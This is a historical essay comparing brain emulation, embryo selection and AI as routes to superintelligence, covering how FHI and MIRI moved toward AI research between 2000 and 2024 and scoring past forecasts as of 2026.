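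Rebecca Roache, an Oxford philosopher who had written on the ethics of enhancement with Bostrom, replied in 2008. She argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance until it was too late to change direction. It would also rule out some of the most valuable work in ethics, since people have to think about possible futures to decide which to bring about. She thought philosophers should spend their time where it does the most good, which depends on the stakes as well as the probability, so an unlikely disaster can deserve more attention than a likely but minor problem.

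Roache's principle is right, but it is difficult to apply when nobody knows the probabilities. A philosopher who wants to write about brain implants can always suppose that they are likely or important enough to justify the article. Nordmann's criticism is still useful for checking whether a writer has begun treating an assumption as fact without saying so. For example, Bostrom and Ord assumed a safe and affordable method of raising intelligence, then concluded that the case for "developing and using" genetic cognitive enhancements was much stronger than people realised. Their assumption justifies using such a method, but the case for developing one also depends on how likely the research is to succeed and what else the money could buy, which they did not try to estimate. The criticism applies less to Persson and Savulescu, at least to their description of the danger, because nuclear weapons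 already existed.

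## Enhancement, brain emulation and AI compared as routes to superintelligence, 2008–2014

Philosophers writing about enhancement mostly asked whether it was ethical for people to raise their own intelligence or their children's. Some of them also asked how far such methods could go. A much cleverer generation might build the first superintelligence, and a brain copied into a computer might become one. Much of this work came from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005 and where Anders Sandberg was a researcher.

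For this question, the size of an enhancement matters. A drug that adds 5 IQ points raises most of the ethical problems discussed in *Beyond Therapy*, but nobody would expect it to produce a superintelligence. A method that adds 100 points might, and then it would matter a great deal whether it came before or after human-level AI.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

In May 2007 the institute held a workshop on brain emulation, whose participants included Hanson, Merkle and Freitas. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the discussions into a research plan, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Like Hanson in 1994, they thought engineers could copy a brain without knowing why it is intelligent, as long as they had a database of its parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment.

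The plan has three stages:

1. **Scanning.** The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so technicians would probably need electron microscopes to photograph slices of a preserved brain. Most of the workshop thought a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres would be enough.
2. **Translation.** Software would correct distortions, trace each cell from slice to slice, find the synapses and estimate how each one behaves.
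3. **Simulation.** A computer would run the resulting model and connect it to a virtual or robotic body. The body matters because people deprived of sensation and movement develop mental problems within days.

The difficulty of the translation stage is the hardest to judge. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a complete map of their connections in 1986. In 2008 they still lacked detailed measurements of the neurons' electrical behavior, so a map of the connections is not enough. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested starting with systems whose workings scientists already know, to test whether software can deduce those workings from images alone.

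Sandberg and Bostrom then proposed emulating a worm, an insect or snail, a mouse and a larger mammal before a human. If researchers trained a snail before scanning it, they could check whether the emulation remembered its training. Such tests are an advantage of emulation over AI. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that people working on AI had no clear measure of how far they were from success.

### How much detail to copy

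Brain emulation is feasible only if the brain's workings can be summarised below some level of detail. Someone who emulates an old computer can ignore the electric currents in its chips, because only the ones and zeros affect what the program does. Nobody knew whether the brain has such a level or where it lies. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven candidates, from crude models of whole brain regions down to quantum physics, and estimated how much computing power most of them would need. The table shows four of them. The earlier date in each range assumes that computers keep improving as fast as supercomputers had, and the later date assumes the slower trend for ordinary computers.

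| Level | What the model includes | Operations per second | When $1 million would buy enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Neurons that fire, and synapses that change | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

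For level 5, they divided the brain's cells into 10¹⁵ small compartments, allowed 1,000 operations to update each one, and assumed 10,000 updates a second:

10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²².

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected human emulation to require a level between 4 and 6. Computing requirements differ ten-million-fold across that range, which amounts to a 45-year difference in timing on the slower trend. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. On the slower trend, this would require a project with about $1 billion to spend, which they thought would bring the date forward by 19 years, to about 2049.

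These figures are much higher than the 10¹⁷ operations per second that Bostrom gave in 1998 as an upper limit for matching the brain. Level 5 needs 100,000 times as much. Engineers who don't understand a brain have to copy everything that might matter, most of which they could leave out if they understood it. Emulation therefore needs less understanding than AI but more computing power, which favours AI if the understanding comes early.

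How much warning people get also depends on which of the three stages matures last. If it is computing power, emulated mice will appear years before emulated humans. If it is scanning or neuroscience, computers will already be powerful enough to emulate humans, and researchers could go from simple animals to people quite suddenly.

### Yudkowsky's bird

Yudkowsky doubted that brain emulation could come before AI, and gave his reasons in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky imagined someone nervous about AI who would rather scan a human into a computer and gradually improve that person until she is superintelligent. He first asked whether this was likely to happen before anyone built an AI, and then whether it would be desirable.

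He thought it was not, for several reasons. The computer would need far more computing power than the brain uses, because it would have to reproduce every biological accident that affects thinking. By the time scanners were good enough to copy a brain, scientists would have spent years trying to understand detailed pictures of its circuits. Making the copy cleverer would require understanding how the brain produces intelligence. It would also be dangerous for the person, since the brain did not evolve to be modified and small chemical changes can cause serious mental illness. Anyone able to do all this would already have more than enough knowledge and computing power to build an AI.

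Yudkowsky compared the plan to enlarging a living bird in stages until it is as big as a Boeing 747 and flies as fast, without killing it or making it very uncomfortable. He argued that building a 747 from scratch, though hard, would be easier.

This is a strong argument against reaching superintelligence by improving an uploaded person, but a weaker one against uploads that nobody improves. Hanson's copied workers are powerful because they are numerous and run fast, and neither copying them nor speeding them up requires a new theory of intelligence. The arguments about computing power and about what scientists would learn on the way to uploading still apply to them.

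In 1999 Yudkowsky had also put AI before uploading, but he treated that as a reason to hurry. By 2008 he was emphasising that more computing power makes AI easier to build but no safer, because programmers can then succeed with methods they don't understand.

### The best of ten embryos

Parents can select an embryo for intelligence without understanding the brain, because they need only a test that predicts which of several embryos would become the most intelligent child. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated how much this could raise intelligence. Carl Shulman had been a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

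Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often produce several embryos, and clinics can test a few cells from each. The average benefit of implanting the best one instead of a random one is

gain = (expected maximum of *n* random draws) × (spread among the embryos).

The first term comes from the bell curve. If you draw ten numbers from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the largest will on average be about 1.54. For the spread, Shulman and Bostrom used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their figures. The best of ten embryos is therefore worth

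1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points.

The standard deviation of 7.5 points is smaller than the 15 points in the whole population because the embryos have the same parents. If genes with simple additive effects account for half the variance in IQ, and half of this genetic variance occurs between siblings, the variance among embryos is 15² × ½ × ½ = 56.25, which gives a standard deviation of 7.5.

| Embryos to choose from | Expected maximum | Gain with a spread of 7.5 |
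|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points |

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain, so one round of selection could not produce a superintelligence. It could still affect science, because a modest rise in average IQ would greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If everyone gained 11.5 points and the spread stayed the same, about 1 in 78 would. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effect over the next 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic.

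### When the test is poor

The figure of 11.5 assumes that a test can detect all the relevant genetic differences, which no test could do. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, calculated what a real test would achieve. Their polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in cognitive scores among 919 young Greek men. They randomly paired the men's genomes to make 500 imaginary couples and simulated ten embryos for each couple.

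With a poor test, the relevant spread is the spread in the embryos' *predicted* scores, since parents can't select for differences they can't see. Using the same assumption about siblings, it is

15 × √0.043 ÷ √2 ≈ 2.2 points,

and the best of ten gains 1.54 × 2.2, or about 3.4. Karavani and colleagues got about 3 in their simulations, and about 2.5 with five embryos, a more typical number for one cycle of treatment. Because the gain rises with the square root of the variation explained, a score would have to explain four times as much to double it.

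The child's actual IQ would also remain very uncertain. For a score this weak, their formula gives a prediction range of about 29 points in either direction, almost as wide as with no test. They also tested selection on height, which genetic scores predict much better, using real families with up to 20 grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

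Other estimates depend mainly on how good the score is. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives a gain of about 6 points from choosing the best of ten embryos with a later score. That is less than the 8 points by which one person's results differ on average between two tests taken 30 days apart. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the limit for scores based on common variants at about 9 points. After allowing for embryos that do not survive storage, implantation or pregnancy, it gives a gain of 0.39 or 0.68 points with the scores of 2016, depending on which group of patients supplied the data.

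### Several generations in a laboratory

MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) was more interested in a technique that Shulman had described in 2009, called iterated embryo selection:

1. Test a number of embryos and choose the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, within about six months.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are large enough, then implant an embryo.

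If each round added the full 11.5 points, ten rounds would add 115 points in about five years, or about 34 with the 2019 score. Both figures are too high, because selection uses up the variation it depends on. A score that works for ordinary people might also stop working for embryos very unlike them. But even a fraction of the larger figure would put a child far above any existing human.

The multiplier was hypothetical in 2014 because nobody had made working human sperm or eggs from stem cells. Repeated crosses between relatives would also cause inbreeding. Shulman and Bostrom proposed avoiding this by starting with many donors or by using part of the selection to remove harmful genes. With many donors, the children would be less closely related to the couple raising them, which might deter parents.

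The philosopher Robert Sparrow called much the same procedure "in vitro eugenics" in an abstract that *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* reprints. He observed that scientists could use it to study inherited disorders as well as to change people. Such research might develop the method even if no parents wanted it.

### The routes in *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), Bostrom compared AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks of people and machines as routes to superintelligence. Like Vinge, he thought that having several routes made eventual success more likely.

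He judged biological enhancement clearly feasible, especially through genetics, and thought it could produce at least weak forms of superintelligence. But it would be slow, and AI researchers could keep improving their programs while the first enhanced children grew up.

Enhanced biological brains would also ultimately be less capable than machines. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2014 ran at about 2 billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, while electronic or optical signals can approach the speed of light. The skull limits the size of a brain, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. People can also copy a program, edit it and undo the changes. Emulated brains would share these advantages, which come from hardware and software in general.

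Bostrom was unenthusiastic about brain implants. Surgery carries risks of infection and bleeding, and he doubted that a faster connection would help healthy people much. The eyes already send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and most of the difficulty is in interpreting that data. Vinge had hoped for more from such links, but his example of a useful slow link was one for a stroke victim, and Bostrom's objection was about healthy people.

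Emulation seemed more promising, but Bostrom did not expect it within 15 years because several of the necessary technologies did not exist. AI was harder to predict. Someone could conceivably find the right idea and write the program on an ordinary computer, though he thought that unlikely in the near future. He thought AI was the most likely route to the first superintelligence, and that enhancement would probably matter mainly by producing cleverer scientists, who would then build AI sooner.

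### Two kinds of risk

It was unclear whether cleverer scientists would make AI safer or just make it arrive sooner. MIRI thought a more intelligent humanity might handle AI more wisely. But it also thought that many researchers could divide up the work of building AI more easily than the work of making it safe, so a larger supply of very able people would help AI development more than safety.

Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A *state risk*, such as an asteroid strike or a war between rival nuclear powers, grows with the time people spend in a dangerous situation. A *step risk* comes from going through a transition and disappears once the transition is over. Crossing a minefield is a step risk because running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

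Unlike state risks, step risks are usually not a reason to hurry, because people can use a delay to make the transition safer. Bostrom thought the largest existential risks were probably step risks, since humanity had already survived natural risks for a very long time.

This distinction helps the case for enhancement. If cleverer people did everything twice as fast, AI would arrive in half the time, but they would have done just as much safety research by then and faced fewer years of risk from asteroids and wars. Bostrom also thought that making a superintelligence safe depends unusually on foresight, because people may not get a second attempt. Extra intelligence should help more with foresight than with work done by trial and error. He therefore thought cognitive enhancement was probably desirable even though it would bring superintelligence closer. This is plausible, but MIRI's point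 about dividing up the work counts against it, and no one had evidence about which effect is larger.

### Aiming for an emulation and getting something else

An emulated person would start with human motives and be easier to predict than an unfamiliar machine, so someone worried about AI might want governments to fund brain emulation. Bostrom thought this could backfire, because emulation research might first produce *neuromorphic* AI, which borrows some of the brain's mechanisms without copying any particular brain.

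Sandberg and Bostrom had mentioned the possibility in 2008 as a potential benefit. If scientists could simulate the cortex's circuits and learning rules efficiently, they might have a general learning system long before they could scan a whole person. In 2014 Bostrom treated it as a danger, because such a system might combine brain-like parts that nobody fully understood with goals that no human has. That would make it harder to control than either a faithful emulation or an AI built from clear principles.

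Even if emulation came first, the emulations or their owners would probably build AI later, so humanity would have to survive two transitions. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that emulation has a 90 per cent chance of going well and leaves the world better prepared, so that the later transition to AI has an 85 per cent chance. The chance of surviving both is about 77 per cent. Suppose also that ordinary AI without emulation has a 70 per cent chance of going well, and that a failed programme to promote emulation leads to neuromorphic AI, which has only a 50 per cent chance. The programme would then have to succeed at least about three times in four to improve humanity's chances.

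Bostrom thought the case for promoting emulation was strongest for people who were very pessimistic about controlling AI but not much worried about neuromorphic AI or a second transition. They would also have to think that emulation and AI would arrive close enough together for extra funding to change which came first. That is hard to reconcile with his view that several of the technologies needed for emulation were missing.

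### Less haste than in 2002

In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence at the top of his list of technologies to promote, mainly so that it would arrive before molecular nanotechnology. In 2014 he still saw the advantage of that order, and added that nanotechnology, by supplying much faster computers, might make it easier to build superintelligence carelessly.

But he no longer thought superintelligence would be about equally dangerous whenever it came. Other things being equal, he now preferred it to come later, because that would leave more time to work out how to control it, and perhaps for countries to become better at cooperating. The two preferences are compatible if people can delay nanotechnology as well. If they can't, they have to weigh the extra time for safety research against the risk of facing nanotechnology without superintelligence to help.

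Most people then alive would die before a slow transition was over, and this remained a reason for haste, as it had been in 2002. Bostrom accepted that people who care mainly about those already living should be willing to run larger risks to get superintelligence soon. For someone who also counts the many generations that might follow, a mistake would be much worse and avoiding a delay of a few decades would matter much less.

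## How organisations and funding moved towards AI, 2000–2024

By the time Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, AI was already the main subject at the two institutes closest to him and Yudkowsky. The Singularity Institute had worked on AI from the start, but had stopped trying to build one and was studying how anyone could do so safely. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had spent much of its early years on human enhancement and turned to AI around 2010. Both had links with Drexler, but neither made nanotechnology its main concern.

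### A charity that meant to build an AI

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. Until 2006, the institute gave its purpose on tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI with reliably benevolent goals. In July 2001 the institute began developing Flare, a programming language for writing such an AI, but cancelled it in 2003.

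The Singularity Institute was close to the nanotechnology enthusiasts. Yudkowsky was a senior associate of the Foresight Institute and asked for donations from readers of its website in a notice titled *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. In a second notice there, he said he hoped to discuss a draft of his proposals at Foresight's next gathering. He published the full version in June 2001 as *Creating Friendly AI*. Drexler, still Foresight's chairman, said the work had begun to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future".

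*Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001), published in April, introduced *Wired*'s readers to Yudkowsky as a 21-year-old who was planning for computers far smarter than people. That June, the Singularity Institute published guidelines for AI developers, which it hoped would come to match the ones Foresight had written for nanotechnology. Both sets recommended precautions for machines that nobody could yet build and depended on developers choosing to follow them.

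In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that the Singularity Institute had made a fundamental error by ignoring the role of politics in making AI safe. Yudkowsky had written that he would expect any rules from Congress to be completely unworkable. He may have been right about Congress, but a careless developer who ignored the institute's guidelines would face no penalty.

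By then Yudkowsky had decided that he did not know how to build an AI safely, but the institute's tax forms did not reflect this for about four more years. In the meantime the institute looked for programmers, and he planned a book on rationality to attract them. It moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and that winter the investor Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations. Thiel and a few other large donors provided most of the institute's income in its first decade.

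From 2006 the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. About 600 people attended the second one. Bailey's (2007) report on it, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, described the institute's chief goal as making sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly, whoever built it. But the institute had not entirely given up on building one itself. Conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2011) record that Yudkowsky was going to an AI conference at Google partly to make contacts for a friendly-AI team "down the line".

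In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. In January MIRI (2013) announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It had passed its rationality training to another charity and would concentrate on research. Researchers it consulted had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". A version of its charitable purpose in Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research* still allows it, "as necessary", to build a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals.

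MIRI received more money after the change. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years from 2020. By July 2022 its grants to MIRI totalled more than $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI also received large cryptocurrency donations, some from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

In 2024 MIRI set up a team to work on AI governance. MIRI took in $1.53 million that year and spent $6.51 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Its assets exceeded its debts by about $15 million, enough to cover the same shortfall for roughly three more years.

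### Enhancement pays the bills at Oxford

Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's own researchers, wrote its fullest history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, but warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased. The technology entrepreneur James Martin, through an Oxford research school named after him, provided the initial funding for what was supposed to be a three-year project. In October 2005 FHI said on its website that it would study how new technologies "may change human beings and transform the human condition".

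The first major project of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), from 2006 to 2008, was its part in ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. FHI and a neighbouring ethics centre handled cognitive enhancement. FHI's researchers were also interested in catastrophic risks and in how to reason about very uncertain questions. In November 2006 FHI helped start Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality and the future, which later led to the forum LessWrong.

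FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. Sandberg quotes a comment written on FHI's behalf that, without unrestricted money, "we have to chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work. So the researchers probably thought enhancement was less important than the large number of papers on it suggests.

Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 volume, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gave a better idea of their other interests. Phoenix and Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wrote its chapter on nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky wrote its chapter on AI, which he had drafted by August 2006. A conference in 2008 brought together people who studied different kinds of catastrophe, with AI as one topic among several.

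Separate chapters on AI and nanotechnology made sense because few people could write well about both. The Extropians had argued mostly about how one technology would affect the other, but separate chapters made it easier to study either danger on its own.

### A chapter gets out of hand

FHI's enhancement work was ending by 2010. Sandberg writes that its likely effect over the coming years looked minor compared with that of AI and catastrophic risks, and that the academic debate had settled into fairly fixed positions. He was looking back from 2024, when the importance of AI was much easier to see, but FHI's activities around 2010 support his account.

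Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing and eventually became *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, where attendees received an early manuscript of the book. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new, spoke at the conference. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

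Drexler, the best-known theorist of nanotechnology, joined FHI in 2011 and was on its staff while AI became its main subject. He continued to work on molecular manufacturing, published *Radical Abundance* in 2013 and contributed more generally to FHI's thinking about engineering and technology.

Most of FHI's money in this period was not specifically for AI. The table lists the main sources Sandberg gives. It leaves out the ENHANCE grant, for which he gives no figure.

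| Source | Dates | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | Starting and running FHI |
| Martin School | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Effects of future technologies |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Shared errors in insurers' risk models |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million | Various |
| Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | 2015 | $1.8 million | AI safety |
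| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2 million | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million | Expansion of FHI's research |

The 2018 grant was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors together had given by 2016. FHI grew to around 40 staff, and its AI governance programme, which began in 2017, became its largest team. FHI also had groups working on biological risks and, later, on the moral status of digital minds, so AI safety was never its only subject.

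FHI did not spend much of the 2018 grant, because Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had limited capacity to hire people and then froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020. The governance team left the university in 2021. In late 2023 the faculty said it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg blames FHI's closure on suffocating bureaucracy, though he admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics and sometimes misjudged how its messages would sound. The faculty might give a different account. FHI did not close for lack of interest in its subject, since governments and the public were paying far more attention to AI in 2024 than when it began.

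### Funders look at nanotechnology

Several of the later funders belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with limited money and time. Its supporters often look for problems that are large, neglected and possible to make progress on. Molecular manufacturing seemed to be both large and neglected. In 2013 the Foresight Institute had an income of $814,135, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had only $2,194.

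Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) was a brief review to help decide whether the subject deserved more research. Nick Beckstead, who had worked with Drexler at FHI, wrote it after interviewing Drexler, Phoenix, two physicists and a neurotechnology researcher who advised Open Philanthropy. Most of them thought some form of the technology was possible in principle. Drexler and Phoenix thought a version powerful enough to be dangerous might take only a decade if people agreed on a route and invested heavily. The other three expected it to take longer.

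Beckstead took the dangers seriously. A factory that could copy itself might let a small group mass-produce drones, or make it much easier to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. Countries might start an arms race, as Gubrud had argued in 1997. Beckstead was very unsure whether grey goo was possible, and Drexler and Phoenix thought other dangers were more likely and would arrive first.

The third condition was the problem. Open Philanthropy could pay for policy research, but it would probably have little influence while scientists disagreed about whether the technology could work. It could also pay for experiments, and Richard Jones, one of the physicists, estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. But enlarging the field might bring the dangers closer. Drexler had only his old idea of factories that could not make weapons, and knew of no technical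 safety research programme comparable to those that MIRI and the Future of Life Institute had proposed for AI.

There was also less reason to hurry. The people Beckstead interviewed thought a sudden leap was extremely unlikely to surprise a close observer, unless a government developed the technology in secret, and they disagreed about how plausible that was. If the warning signs would be clear, a funder could reasonably spend its money elsewhere and come back when they appeared, as long as someone was watching for them.

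Ben Snodin, who had a doctorate in DNA nanotechnology and had worked at FHI, returned to the question seven years later. Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, considered a broader category that he called advanced nanotechnology, which had to perform at least roughly as well as a modest version of Drexler's factories but could work differently. He gave these estimates, which he described as rough and unstable:

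- a 20–70 per cent chance that the technology is possible at all
- a median arrival date of 2110 if it is possible
- a 4–5 per cent chance that it arrives by 2040
- a 1–2 per cent chance that it arrives by 2040 if it has to come before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

The last two figures imply that if nanotechnology comes soon, it will probably be because AI arrived first and helped to develop it. In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted to finish AI quickly because he expected nanotechnology within about a decade. On Snodin's estimates, someone who feared nanotechnology in the next 20 years would have more reason to worry about what AI might do with it than about which would arrive first.

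Snodin guessed that researchers had come about 10 per cent of the way to atomically precise manufacturing in 35 years. They had not greatly improved on the methods IBM used to move single atoms in 1989, and the first steps towards the technology had few commercial uses. He accepted that a well-funded project might go much faster, because hardly anyone had tried one. He still wanted two or three people to spend at least half their time on nanotechnology strategy within three years. That was a small request, but the subject had employed the equivalent of at most half a full-time person over the previous five years.

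*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2022 profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also judged the problem less urgent because so little money was going into the technology. The profile added that it might be too early to affect the outcome, and that raising interest in the subject might speed up something harmful. It drew largely on work by Open Philanthropy and Snodin, so it provides little independent support for their conclusions.

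The Foresight Institute continued to support nanotechnology, but it too began funding AI safety, including work on computer security, brain emulation and cooperation among many AI systems. In 2023 it held a workshop on brain emulation with FHI in Oxford. Foresight kept more of the old mixture of subjects than most AI funders did.

### Why AI and not the others

The institutes turned to AI too early for the success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to explain their choice. The Singularity Institute chose AI in 2000, and FHI held its first AI conference in January 2011. In 2012 a deep-learning network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and rapid progress followed in language, games and many other areas. This progress helps explain why the subject continued to grow, and why students, companies and governments began to take it seriously.

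Slow progress in nanotechnology explains why people lost interest in it, but in 2010 most experts did not think AI was advancing quickly either. An important difference was that people worried about AI could work on the problem, first by analysing how a future machine's goals might go wrong and later by running experiments on real learning systems. People worried about nanofactories had no agreed design to work on. Most of the danger came from weapons and politics, which were hard to plan for while scientists doubted that nanofactories were possible.

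Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence would help with the dangers of nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology would not help with those of superintelligence. Anyone who accepted this would probably choose to work on AI even if both technologies were equally far away.

Concern about reputation seems to have been less of a reason for leaving enhancement than for leaving nanotechnology. Sandberg says that academic and public interest in the ethics of enhancement was still strong when FHI moved on, and the European Union had been willing to pay for it. AI risk was hardly a safer choice for an ambitious academic, since many AI researchers doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. FHI's staff began publishing at AI conferences partly to persuade them otherwise. Concern about reputation probably influenced how people presented their work, as MIRI's change of name suggests.

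Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* while FHI was already turning to AI, so the book cannot have caused that turn. It more plausibly affected funding. Sandberg reports that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success, and the largest grants came from 2015 onwards. But deep learning results were becoming hard to ignore in the same years, so it is difficult to say how much of the increase came from the book.

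Donors clearly affected how fast the institutes grew. They seem to have had less influence on the original choice of subject, at least at FHI, which took up AI while its funders were paying mostly for other things. The funders also got some of their ideas from the people they supported. Beckstead had worked at FHI before he reviewed nanotechnology for Open Philanthropy, which later became FHI's largest funder. The agreement between funders and researchers is therefore weaker evidence for giving AI priority than it would be if they had reached their views separately. Beckstead disclosed his connection to FHI, and it does not make his review wrong.

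Once money was available, the gap between the subjects was likely to grow. By the late 2010s, a graduate interested in AI governance could apply for a job on FHI's largest team, while one interested in nanotechnology strategy would have had almost no colleagues. Snodin himself, who now uses the name Benedict Bruckamp, had moved to more general work on existential risk by 2023. That December he published reflections on helping to start new projects to reduce risks from AI.

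## What was forecast, and what had happened by 2026

By the early 2020s most of the money and staff had gone to AI, but the early writers had expected the three fields to be much more evenly matched. Many of them gave dates, so their forecasts can be checked.

### The dates

Vinge gave specific dates so that people could check his forecast. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for 30 years, so Vinge named 2005 and 2030 instead of saying "within 30 years". In 2003 he added that the range still seemed reasonable.

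Yudkowsky gave the most detailed forecasts. In *The Plan to Singularity* he put a 95 per cent chance on nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020 if progress continued at the same rate. His central estimate was 2012, which he then moved to 2010 or earlier. In a message to the Extropians list in early 1999, he had given humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. He expected a nanotechnological war before 2015, perhaps as early as 2003, but thought the most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020. In October 2000 the Singularity Institute estimated on its website that its own AI would pass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, and warned that this depended heavily on funding.

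Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, used arithmetic to set the date of the singularity at 2045. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. One year's spending would then buy

10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵

calculations per second, a billion times his estimate for all living human brains. The choice of a billion is arbitrary. On the same trend, machines would match all human brains in the early 2030s and pass them a thousandfold a few years later, so a lower threshold would have given a date in the 2030s.

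In 2002, Kurzweil also bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a demanding version of Turing's conversation test by 2029. In a dialogue in his book, a woman from 2104 recalls that biotechnology reached full pace around 2014 and nanotechnology about ten years later.

Drexler told *Wired* in 1993 that he expected electronic devices to shrink to the size of molecules around 2015, so that a million of that era's supercomputers would fit in a pocket. Elon University includes this forecast in its collection of old predictions.

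| Forecaster | Forecast | Date | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Failed |
| Drexler, 1986 | Assemblers | 1996–2036 | Open |
| Drexler, 1993 | Molecule-sized devices, a million supercomputers in a pocket | About 2015 | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Superintelligence, more than 50 per cent likely | By 2037 | Open |
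| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputers that perform 10¹⁷ operations per second | 2015–2024 | Correct |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnological war | 2003–2015 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 1999–2000 | Molecular nanotechnology, 95 per cent likely | 2002–2020 | Failed |
| Singularity Institute, 2000 | AI beyond human intelligence | 2005–2020 | Failed |
| Joy, 2000 | Assemblers, quite likely | By 2020 | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Nanotechnology hits its stride | About 2024 | Failed |
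| Kurzweil, 2002 | Computer passes a strict Turing test | By 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Open |

The only forecast that has come true is about hardware. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2018, well inside the range Bostrom had extrapolated from past doubling times. Every forecast of a new invention by a date that has now passed has failed. The forecasts still open deserve little credit yet, since most are open only because they have later dates.

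Some hardware forecasts were also wrong. A good smartphone of 2015 was roughly as fast as the best supercomputer of 1993, so a pocket could hold the equivalent of about one supercomputer, not the million Drexler had forecast. Kurzweil expected that by the 2010s most computing would no longer happen in rectangular boxes, but the phones people used throughout that decade were still rectangular.

Nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of extinction, so people's survival is weak evidence that the danger was small. But the main reason Yudkowsky's war did not happen is that nobody could build the weapons it required, rather than that people were lucky.

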